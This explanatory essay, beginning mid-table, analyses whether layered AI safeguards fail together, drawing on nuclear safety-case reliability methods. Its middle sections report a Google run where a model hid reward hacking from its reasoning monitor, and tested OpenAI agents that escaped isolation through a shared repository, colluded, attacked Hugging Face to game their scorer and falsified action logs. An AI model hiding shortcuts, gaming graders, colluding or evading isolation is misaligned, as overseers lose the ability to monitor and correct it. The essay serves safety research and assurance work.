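| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
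| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three methods share five vulnerabilities. All three fit the standard way of building a language model, in which developers first train it on a large body of text and then adjust its behaviour with examples and feedback, so adding them takes little extra work. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are also vulnerable to collusion because both can use one AI system to supervise another.

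Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, since generalisation is the only condition to which both are clearly vulnerable. But the combination would not provide much depth, because under five of the seven conditions one method would be vulnerable and only the other would remain. The two methods may also be hard to combine, because nobody is known to have built debate into the training of a leading model.

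Scientist AI has only one clear vulnerability in the table and iterated amplification only two, but both are vulnerable to cost. A company that adopted either might fall behind its competitors, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue them instead. Unlike the other conditions, cost can keep a safeguard from being used at all. It could also affect many companies at once, since competition gives each a reason to drop the same expensive measures. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judged their own risks relative to what competitors were doing, which could weaken standards across the industry.

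### Shared exposure and joint failure

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. The entries in their table are judgements, and some rest on little evidence. For example, they consider AI feedback vulnerable to emergent misalignment mainly because it resembles human feedback and changes the model in a similar way. They list weak-to-strong training as vulnerable to deception, but acknowledge that good enough supervision might prevent it.

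The published table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be vulnerable to both. The preprint, Dung and Mai (2025), has the same inconsistency. The text also concludes that Scientist AI is vulnerable to extreme capability, which the table leaves unclear. If the text is right in each case, iterated amplification has four vulnerabilities instead of two, and Scientist AI has at least two instead of one. This would weaken the case for the two expensive methods but would not affect the overlap among the three cheap ones.

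The choice of conditions also makes overlap more likely, because Dung and Mai looked for general conditions that could affect many methods. They left out more specific ones, such as whether it is easier to persuade a judge of a truth than of a falsehood, which matters mainly for debate.

Above all, two methods can be vulnerable to the same condition without usually failing together. Dung and Mai count a method as vulnerable if the condition gives it a "non-negligible chance" of failing. Suppose two methods each fail 3 percent of the time, always under one shared condition, and that under this condition their failures are independent. The chance that both fail depends on how often the condition occurs and how dangerous it is:

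| How often the condition occurs | Chance that each method then fails | Both methods fail |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3% | 0.09% |
| 10% of the time | 30% | 0.9% |
| 3% of the time | 100% | 3% |

All three rows would look the same in Dung and Mai's table, but joint failure is 33 times as common in the last row as in the first. In the first row, the two methods are fully independent even though they share a vulnerability. Eckhardt and Lee's result for software has the same basis, because variation in difficulty makes programs fail together.

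The analysis also leaves out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, and mostly covers how developers train or design a model. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that adding AI feedback to human feedback provides two independent layers, but little information about how a training method would combine with a sandbox or a monitor. Dung and Mai regard the omitted safeguards as promising partly because they work so differently.

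### A training mistake that weakened a monitor

Training and monitoring are not fully separate safeguards when the monitor reads what the model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), from Google, describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

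Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model was probably hacking more often and mentioning it less, so anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning alone would have thought it was working well. Signs in the model's solutions suggest that the number of hacks rose by 26 percent. If so, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, roughly a fourfold increase.

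Google also examined a comparable run after hiding the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures don't show how often a production model hides its shortcuts.

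The result still matters for layered safeguards because one training mistake damaged a separate layer. Suppose a reasoning monitor catches every hack the model mentions and misses the rest, while an independent check of the model's actions misses 1 hack in 5. About 2 percent of hacks would get past both before the mistake and more than 7 percent afterwards, even though nobody had changed either monitor.

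Google used the incident to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. This policy removes one link between training and monitoring, but others may remain. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. Dragan and Popa report more reassuring results for Argon, which did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

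### Isolated agents that acted together

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to attack software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its two investigators worked at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

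Each agent had its own sandbox, but the sandboxes shared a coupling factor, an internal repository that supplied their software packages. The repository was apparently not designed to keep its users apart, which let the agents discover one another and exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Counting each sandbox as a separate barrier would have greatly overstated the protection.

Many of the agents also had the same motive. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. They wanted to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

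Once in contact, the agents could do things none of them could have done alone. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. Tests of single agents in properly separated sandboxes would not have revealed this behavior.

The failure of isolation also affected the records a monitor would need. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of its actions, though only on a small scale. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

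OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company deliberately weakened another layer, the models' usual safeguards, before the test so that it could measure the models' full abilities. That is a reasonable way to test for dangerous skills, but it meant that isolation mattered most when other protections were weakest. Suppose isolation fails in 1 test in 100, and the usual safeguards fail to prevent an attack in 1 case in 10. If those failures are independent, both occur in 1 test in 1,000. With the usual safeguards switched off, the risk rises to 1 test in 100. A calculation based on the safeguards in a public product would therefore not apply to the test.

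OpenAI responded by strengthening the security of its research environments and expanding its monitoring of written reasoning, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. These measures address different parts of the problem, but Google's training mistake shows that more monitoring helps only while the model's reasoning remains informative.

### When one agent's cheating leads to another's

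The agents' shared motive and repository resemble a common cause, but the cheating also spread through their messages. In the typical case METR describes, an agent came across the message board and then joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message. Over time, they used it mainly to share information and ideas, most of them about ways to cheat.

The messages can't account for all of the cheating, because many agents with impossible tasks had begun looking for ways to cheat before they found one another. An agent that joined the attack may have been following others, acting on a motive it already had, or both.

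A failure that spreads from one agent to another is closer to a cascade than to a common-cause failure. If a badly written instruction leads every agent to cheat, removing the first cheater leaves the others just as likely to cheat, so developers have to correct the instruction. If the agents are copying the first cheater, developers have to limit what agents can see of one another's work, and removing that cheater early could protect the rest.

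Adding agents also raises the risk of a failure that spreads from one agent to the rest, but not the risk of one that reaches them all through a shared instruction. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to cheat on its own, and a single cheat always spreads to the whole group, the chance that the group ends up cheating is about 1 percent with 10 agents and 23 percent with 256. A faulty instruction with a 1 percent chance of affecting everyone would be a 1 percent risk in both groups.

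A problem that spreads from agent to agent gives a developer some time to respond, whereas a bad update can affect every copy within minutes. OpenAI's agents set up their main message board on 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A monitor that detected the first messages could have acted before most of the agents had joined. If that monitor were an AI model, it would need protection too, because the messages might influence it as they influenced the agents.

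### Why imperfect layers are still worth having

This evidence doesn't mean that developers should rely on fewer layers. Eslamimehr notes that even strongly correlated layers can't all miss a harmful request together more often than the best layer misses one alone. Suppose one filter misses 1,000 harmful requests a year, and a second filter with many of the same weaknesses catches only 40 percent of those. The second filter still stops 400 requests. The product rule would give a higher number, but stopping 400 may be enough to justify adding the filter.

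Layers of different kinds should share fewer weak points. A sandbox can block access to a database without interpreting the request, and a fixed rule does not inherit a language model's misconceptions. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly measured safeguards for agents' actions and found that AI judges often missed the same dangerous actions, while a rule-based layer and an AI judge failed almost independently. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards.

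Different layers can also expose each other's failures. Google noticed the effect of its training mistake by comparing the model's solutions with its written reasoning. After OpenAI's isolation failed, METR could still read the agents' reasoning, which showed that the agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In both cases, the second source of information let people understand the failure and correct its causes, but did not prevent it.

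When an AI system has to take many steps to cause harm, even one imperfect monitor has several chances to detect it. If the monitor has an independent 20 percent chance of detecting each step, a ten-step plan has only about an 11 percent chance of going undetected. Correlation between the monitor's misses can remove this benefit. If it detects one plan in five and misses every step of the others, 80 percent of plans will go undetected no matter how many steps they have.

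These arguments are convincing as long as adding a layer doesn't weaken the others. But it can, as Sagan argued about guards who take more risks because they feel better protected. A developer might relax its filters because it trusts its sandbox, or approve a more dangerous test because a monitor is in place. The developer should then compare the whole arrangement before and after the change. An extra monitor that catches half of all harmful actions does no good if the developer responds by taking risks that double the number of those actions.

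Dung and Mai also favour using several layers over searching for one perfect method. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails in different circumstances to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. Suppose a developer's existing safeguards miss 1 percent of harmful actions, and it can add only one more. The first candidate misses only 10 percent of harmful actions overall, but it misses 90 percent of those that get past the existing safeguards. The second misses 40 percent of harmful actions, whether or not the other safeguards caught them. Adding the first would reduce the total missed to 0.9 percent, and adding the second would reduce it to 0.4 percent. A developer who tested each candidate alone would choose the first, because it misses fewer harmful actions overall, even though the second would reduce the total more.

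## Arguing in a safety case that layers will not fail together, 2003 to 2026

A developer who chooses layers that fail in different circumstances still has to convince others that they do. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument that relies on several layers must show how often each one fails, what the layers share, and why no shared cause of failure is likely enough to matter.

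Whether a shared cause is too likely depends on the developer's target. Suppose the target for all the layers failing together is *t* and a shared cause has probability *c*. Eslamimehr shows that the product of the layers' separate failure rates can then be at most (*t* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). If the target is 1 missed attack in 1,000 and the shared cause has a probability of 1 in 2,000, the layers' separate failures can add only about another 1 in 2,000. If the shared cause has a probability of 1 in 500, the developer misses the target, and stronger layers won't help. Eslamimehr wants developers to estimate *c* from adversarial tests and include the estimate in the evidence for each release.

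Many AI developers have not clearly defined how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they assessed below 25 percent on this. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Without a defined limit, a reviewer can't tell whether a shared cause with a probability of 1 in 2,000 is negligible or a reason to stop.

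### Two lines of evidence

A safety case can also back up one argument with another. The case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, had two "legs". One relied on the quality of the development process, and the other on direct examination of the finished software. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004), Bloomfield and Littlewood asked how much confidence a second leg adds. They had presented an earlier version of the work in 2003.

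Each leg of the argument combines evidence with assumptions. For example, about 4,600 test demands without a failure support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands with 99 percent confidence, but only if the tests resemble real use. If an assessor is only 99 percent sure that they do, doubt about the claim rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

Write α for the doubt that remains when the assumption is true, and *p* for the probability that it is false. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is, which gives:

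doubt with one leg = α(1 − *p*) + *p*

If both figures are 10 percent, the doubt is 19 percent and the confidence is 81 percent. More tests reduce α, but they can't raise the confidence above 90 percent, because the assessor still has a 10 percent doubt about whether they are the right tests.

A second leg with a different assumption can reduce that doubt. Suppose, again cautiously, that two sound legs are no more convincing than one. If *r* is the probability that both assumptions are false, then:

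doubt with two legs = α(1 − *r*) + *r*

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (they are independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they are never both false) | 90% |

In the first row, the second leg adds nothing. Assumptions can fail together for much the same reason that programs do. An assessor who learns that the tests did not resemble real use may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the system in general and so also wrote the wrong specification.

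A different kind of evidence can help more. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification leaves no statistical doubt if the specification is right. If there is a 10 percent chance that the specification is wrong, the proof alone gives 90 percent confidence. Adding the testing leg raises this to 98.1 percent if the two legs' assumptions are independent, but leaves it at 90 percent if they are always false together.

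Bloomfield and Littlewood were wary of expecting too much from independent reviewers. They cited a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light, which found that more than a century of checking by separate groups had not stopped physicists from being overconfident about their accuracy. They thought engineers might choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but expected such arguments to need more evidence, because each leg of the argument could assume less.

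### A complex channel with a simple backup

Sizewell B also has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed that pairing a complex system with a simple one allows a calculation that isn't possible with two complex systems.

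They call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that breaks the safety requirements, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, but a very simple one might be, and assessors can estimate the probability that it isn't. For a complex channel A and a simple channel B, the argument is:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
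3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
4. B's design either contains a fault or does not, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. Learning that A has failed on this demand therefore gives no information about whether B is imperfect.
5. The two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, both fail on at most 1 demand in 100,000.

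Step 4 would be wrong for two ordinary channels, because a demand that defeats A is more likely to be a hard one, and B is more likely to fail on hard demands too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem because step 3 assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A. If B were an ordinary channel that failed on 1 demand in 100, the two could fail together as often as 1 time in 1,000.

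The 1 in 100 is the chance that B's design is faulty, so it doesn't grow with use. Leaving shared causes aside, the chance that the two channels ever fail together is at most 1 in 100, however many demands they face. By contrast, a system with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each demand would have a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100,000 demands. But if a company installs the same simple channel in a thousand systems, there is a 1 in 100 chance that all thousand have a faulty backup.

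### Adding doubts about both channels

The calculation so far treats the two probabilities as known, but assessors have to estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, A fails on 2 demands in 10,000 and B has a 0.2 percent chance of being imperfect. If they are careless, the figures are 18 in 10,000 and 1.8 percent. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the bound on joint failure rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1.64 in 100,000. The assessor's uncertainty about the developers has the same effect here as uneven difficulty has on programs.

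Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by reserving a probability *C* for shared causes and for any other link between the assessor's beliefs about the channels. They assume that both channels always fail if such a cause exists:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, following the limits that British nuclear assessors set on such claims. With the earlier figures, the total is about 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved both A's figure and B's chance of imperfection to 1 in 10,000, the product would fall a thousandfold, to 1 in 100 million. The total would only halve, because in any layered system it cannot fall below *C*, the reserve for shared causes.

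Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo developed an alternative method that multiplies the two claimed probabilities and adds the assessor's doubts about them. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90 percent confident that B's chance of being imperfect is below 1 in 10,000. The assessor can then be 85 percent confident that both fail on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. The method does not assume that the two beliefs are independent, but it gives no figure for how likely both are to fail if the 15 percent doubt turns out to be justified.

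The bound depends on several conditions:

- Either channel can make the system safe without the other.
- The channels share almost no equipment, such as sensors or a device that combines their outputs.
- Assessors judge B's perfection against the right safety requirements.
- The tests of A resemble the demands it will face in use.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident in which a simple monitor failed to meet the first condition. On 8 February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the one that seemed healthier could not send its commands. A separate unit measured fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The warning was therefore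 not a real backup, because it could reach the crew only if the aircraft had correctly diagnosed the fault in the main system. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

The probability of imperfection is also hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged that nobody had experience of assessing it, and chose a deliberately cautious figure of 1 in 100. Aviation gives some reason to think that carefully built software can meet its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements themselves. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. This record supports a low probability that B is imperfect, but also suggests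 that much of the remaining risk belongs in *C*.

### Which AI safeguards could be the simple part

For an AI system, channel A might be the model's own training together with its filters, and channel B a safeguard that limits what the model can do. The table gives rough judgements about some candidates:

| Safeguard | Could it be free of relevant faults? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on spending | Yes, if every payment passes through it | Small payments can also do harm |
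| Short list of permitted commands | Yes | Permitted commands may be harmful in combination |
| No network connection | Yes, if no other service provides a route out | The model can't do work that needs a connection |
| Switch that halts the model | The switch could be | Someone or something has to decide to use it |
| Program that checks a mathematical proof | Yes | The proof may be of the wrong statement |
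| AI monitor, filter or probe | No | It is known to miss some cases |

An AI monitor known to miss some attacks has a probability of imperfection of 1, so the formula gives the same bound as for channel A alone. The monitor may still stop many attacks, but the developer has to show this by measuring how often both layers fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish two ways of supporting an AI component. A simple, thoroughly checked guard can increase both safety and the confidence that assessors can justify. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where checking a result is easier than producing it. A second, separately developed AI model probably also increases safety significantly, but it adds much less confidence because nobody can easily say how much it helps in a particular case.

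An attacker who can keep trying may eventually find a request that always defeats A, so a cautious assessor would set A's failure probability to 1. The bound is then *C* plus the probability that B is imperfect, or slightly over 1 in 100 in the example. That is much weaker than 1 in 100,000, but unlike an estimate from random tests, it does not depend on how clever the attacker is, as long as the attacker can't switch B off or bypass it.

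Guards work best when the harm is easy to define. A program can check whether an agent has tried to spend more than $1,000, but it can't reliably check whether a conversation is manipulating someone. The "guaranteed safe" AI proposal tries to extend guards to more harms by combining a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby found this promising compared with the other plans they examined, but pointed out that it explicitly covered only three of their eight steps for engineering a critical system. It left out analyzing hazards and checking requirements, which they consider among the most difficult and failure-prone steps.

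### How AI safety cases treat dependence

Bloomfield and Rushby presented their paper at a conference held by the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Apart from the guaranteed-safe proposal, none of the company or government frameworks they had examined mentioned diversity or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on methods such as adversarial testing, and on adjusting the model when it performed badly. By late 2026, OpenAI and Google were both describing layered safeguards, but describing several layers does not show that they would fail separately.

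*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), from researchers at the institute and the safety organisation Redwood Research, goes further. It considers a hypothetical AI agent that might leak a company's secrets. A red team, playing the attacker, designs models that try to get data past the safeguards in an imitation of the company's systems. Because the safeguards face these attacks together, the result includes any overlap in what they miss. The argument still assumes that the red team has brought out the model's full abilities and that the safeguards will work as well in real use. If either assumption is wrong, the test could underestimate the risk for every layer at once.

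AI safety cases can also have several legs. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) list three kinds of argument developers might use: the model is unable to cause the harm, control measures would prevent it, or the model can be trusted not to try. The first two can fail together, because testers who underestimate the model may wrongly conclude both that it can't carry out an attack and that the safeguards would stop an attempt. This is the case in the first row of Bloomfield and Littlewood's table, where the second leg adds little or nothing.

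McDermid and colleagues ask whether the idea of common-mode failure could help assess the strength of AI guardrails. They suggest that a safety case could count each triggering of a safeguard as an incident. They reason that the risk should still be acceptable because several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was harmed. But that depends on the safeguards not failing together, and counting triggers can't show whether they do, because an attack that gets past every safeguard triggers none of them. If the count falls from 100 a month to 50, there may be fewer attacks, or more of them may be getting through.

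The principles in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* include stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy". The more recent *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

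A safety case for OpenAI's training runs would need to examine whether two of their safeguards could fail together. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the runs have no live internet access and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. Both safeguards could fail at once if engineers used the same list of possible connections to decide what to block and what to monitor, because a route missing from the list would defeat both. The package repository through which OpenAI's agents communicated in July 2026 is the kind of route such a list might omit. A convincing safety case would show that the monitor detects outgoing traffic without relying on the list.

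### Comparing the evidence

Developers can support a claim of separate failures in several ways:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Map of shared dependencies | Links to remove before anything fails | Links nobody recorded, and how much each one matters |
| Tests of all the layers together | How often everything fails, without assuming independence | Rare failures and situations the tests leave out |
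| Removing one layer at a time | What each layer adds to the others | The value of two layers that duplicate each other |
| Separate teams and data | That some routes for a shared mistake are closed | Beliefs the teams have in common |

As a starting point for the map, Ghanem lists six things that AI models used to build and check software might share: training data, model ancestry, training methods and vendor, tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing another vendor removes only some of this overlap, since two vendors may train on the same public code. Ghanem suggests a test for each item. For instance, to find out whether two models share training data, researchers could plant harmless markers in public sources and see whether both models pick them up.

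A map doesn't show how much a link matters, so Ghanem also proposes dividing the share of the builder's own flaws that a checker misses by the share of independently planted flaws that it misses. If a checker misses 30 percent of the builder's flaws but only 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the builder's flaws escape three times as often as they would if the checker's failures were independent of the builder's. This method requires a set of known flaws, and the builder's flaws and the planted ones must be equally hard to find, or the ratio will partly measure the difference in difficulty. Ghanem's central claim, that models with a shared background fail together when they build, defend and test software, has not yet been measured across all three roles.

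Tests of the whole system give the most direct evidence, because testers can count joint failures without modelling their causes. But supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 99 percent confidence takes about 460,000 realistic tests without a joint failure. Littlewood and Rushby's approach is attractive where a simple guard is available, because testers can support a rate of 1 in 1,000 for the complex channel with about 4,600 tests without a failure, and other assessors can examine the guard.

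Removing layers shows what each one contributes, but removing only one at a time can mislead. Suppose a developer runs the same 10,000 attacks against different combinations of three layers:

| Layers running | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 |
| B and C | 12 |
| A and B | 11 |
| A and C | 100 |
| B only | 500 |

Turning off both A and C makes the system miss fifty times as many attacks, but turning off either one alone makes almost no difference. A and C catch nearly the same attacks, so the system needs one of them alongside B but gains little from having both. The developer can learn this only by removing layers in pairs, and might conclude from removing them one at a time that neither A nor C is useful. Removing pairs can also expose hidden dependencies, for example if turning off isolation lets the model alter the logs that a monitor reads.

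Separate teams and data are the weakest of these when a developer offers them alone, because they describe how people built the layers, not how the layers fail. Experiments with independently written programs and with models from different families found substantial overlap in their failures. Separation is still a reason to expect a good result from the joint tests.

### Whether a list of shared causes can be complete

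The case for generic safeguards is that nobody can list every hazard. A developer who can't predict how a model will misbehave can still limit its access, monitor its actions and keep a way to stop it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe guards that keep a system within safe limits by monitoring a few external measurements. Similarly, a vet can monitor an animal's health from its temperature, breathing and heart rate without knowing every disease it might have. US nuclear plants applied the same idea of generic protection when they bought portable pumps after Fukushima.

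The objection is that a safety case with several generic safeguards must also show that nothing disables them together. This requires a search for shared causes, which produces another list that may be incomplete. Engineers traditionally handle the endless variety of possible events by designing for worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby warn of a related difficulty for AI, where it may be hard to list a set of events that covers enough of the possibilities.

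A more systematic search helps. IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* sets out three ways to look for gaps: by the functions that risk management should perform, by the stages of a model's development, and by the threats it faces. A gap that people overlook with one approach may be obvious with another. But if the same people use all three, they will probably miss anything they have never thought of each time. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument finished when the people making it can't conceive of new information that would change their judgement, which is a demanding standard but still depends on what those people can imagine.

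The objection is right about independence, but it understates what generic safeguards achieve, because a list of shared causes can be much shorter than a list of hazards. A hazard list has to cover everything that might go wrong, while a list of shared causes can start from what each safeguard needs to work. An engineer at Fukushima Daiichi who wrote down that every generator needed switchgear, and that nearly all the switchgear was in low rooms, would have found the weakness without predicting a tsunami. An AI monitor's needs include complete logs, a working connection, an accurate policy and a model that doesn't share the agent's mistakes.

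That list can still be incomplete. Some needs become obvious only after a failure, as when Facebook discovered that its repair tools needed the network they were meant to repair. A capable AI system may also create links that the designers never intended, as the agents did when they used the package repository as a message board. A list of needs is therefore more reliable for equipment that stays as its designers built it than for safeguards around a system that can look for ways past them.

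### What tests on known cases leave open

More tests can't close this gap if they all come from cases the developer already knows. Suppose that a fraction *u* of the situations in real use are of kinds that the tests never include. Let *m* be the rate at which all layers fail in the familiar situations and *M* the rate in the others. Then:

P(all fail) = (1 − *u*) × *m* + *u* × *M*

Testing can show that *m* is tiny, but it gives no information about *u* or *M*. If an unknown cause affects 1 situation in 100 and always defeats every layer, the true failure rate is at least 1 percent. A million tests that never include that cause would produce the same results whether or not it existed.

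OpenAI tested a new monitoring system for long-running models by replaying a small set of cases in which a model had taken actions its developers did not want. The new system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model explored other computers on OpenAI's internal network without a good reason. The result is good evidence that the changes fixed known weaknesses. But the set could include only incidents that somebody had noticed, so it could not contain an action that had escaped every earlier check.

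A developer can get a partial answer by giving the testing to a new team that has not seen the earlier cases and counting how many kinds of joint failure it finds. If 1,000 attacks produce five kinds that each appear exactly once, a standard statistical estimate puts the chance that the next attack will reveal a new kind at about 5 in 1,000. A high figure means the search is far from finished, while a low one is reassuring only about the kinds of attack this team would try.

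A safety case can also reserve some probability for causes nobody has found, as Littlewood and Rushby do with *C*. A developer who reserves 1 in 1,000 can't claim a lower failure rate than that, however good the test results are. The size of the reserve is a judgement. British nuclear assessors could draw on decades of operating experience when they settled on 1 in 100,000. AI developers have a much shorter record, and their systems change every few months, so a responsible reserve would have to be much larger.

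Reviewers can look for what a safety case's authors missed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing each doubt into the case as a separate claim, which the authors must either refute or accept as a remaining risk. They also see value in a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. For layered safeguards, a reviewer would make the strongest argument that a single event could defeat them all, and so would have a reason to look for links between the layers that the authors would prefer not to find.

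Finally, developers can limit the damage from a cause they haven't identified. If an agent can read only 100 customer records a day, it can expose at most 100 a day until someone notices, even if every monitor fails. Bloomfield and Rushby urge developers to plan for recovery as well as prevention, but they distinguish losses that people can repair from those they can't, such as the release of secret information. A daily limit does little to prevent such a release if the secret is in one of the first records the agent reads.
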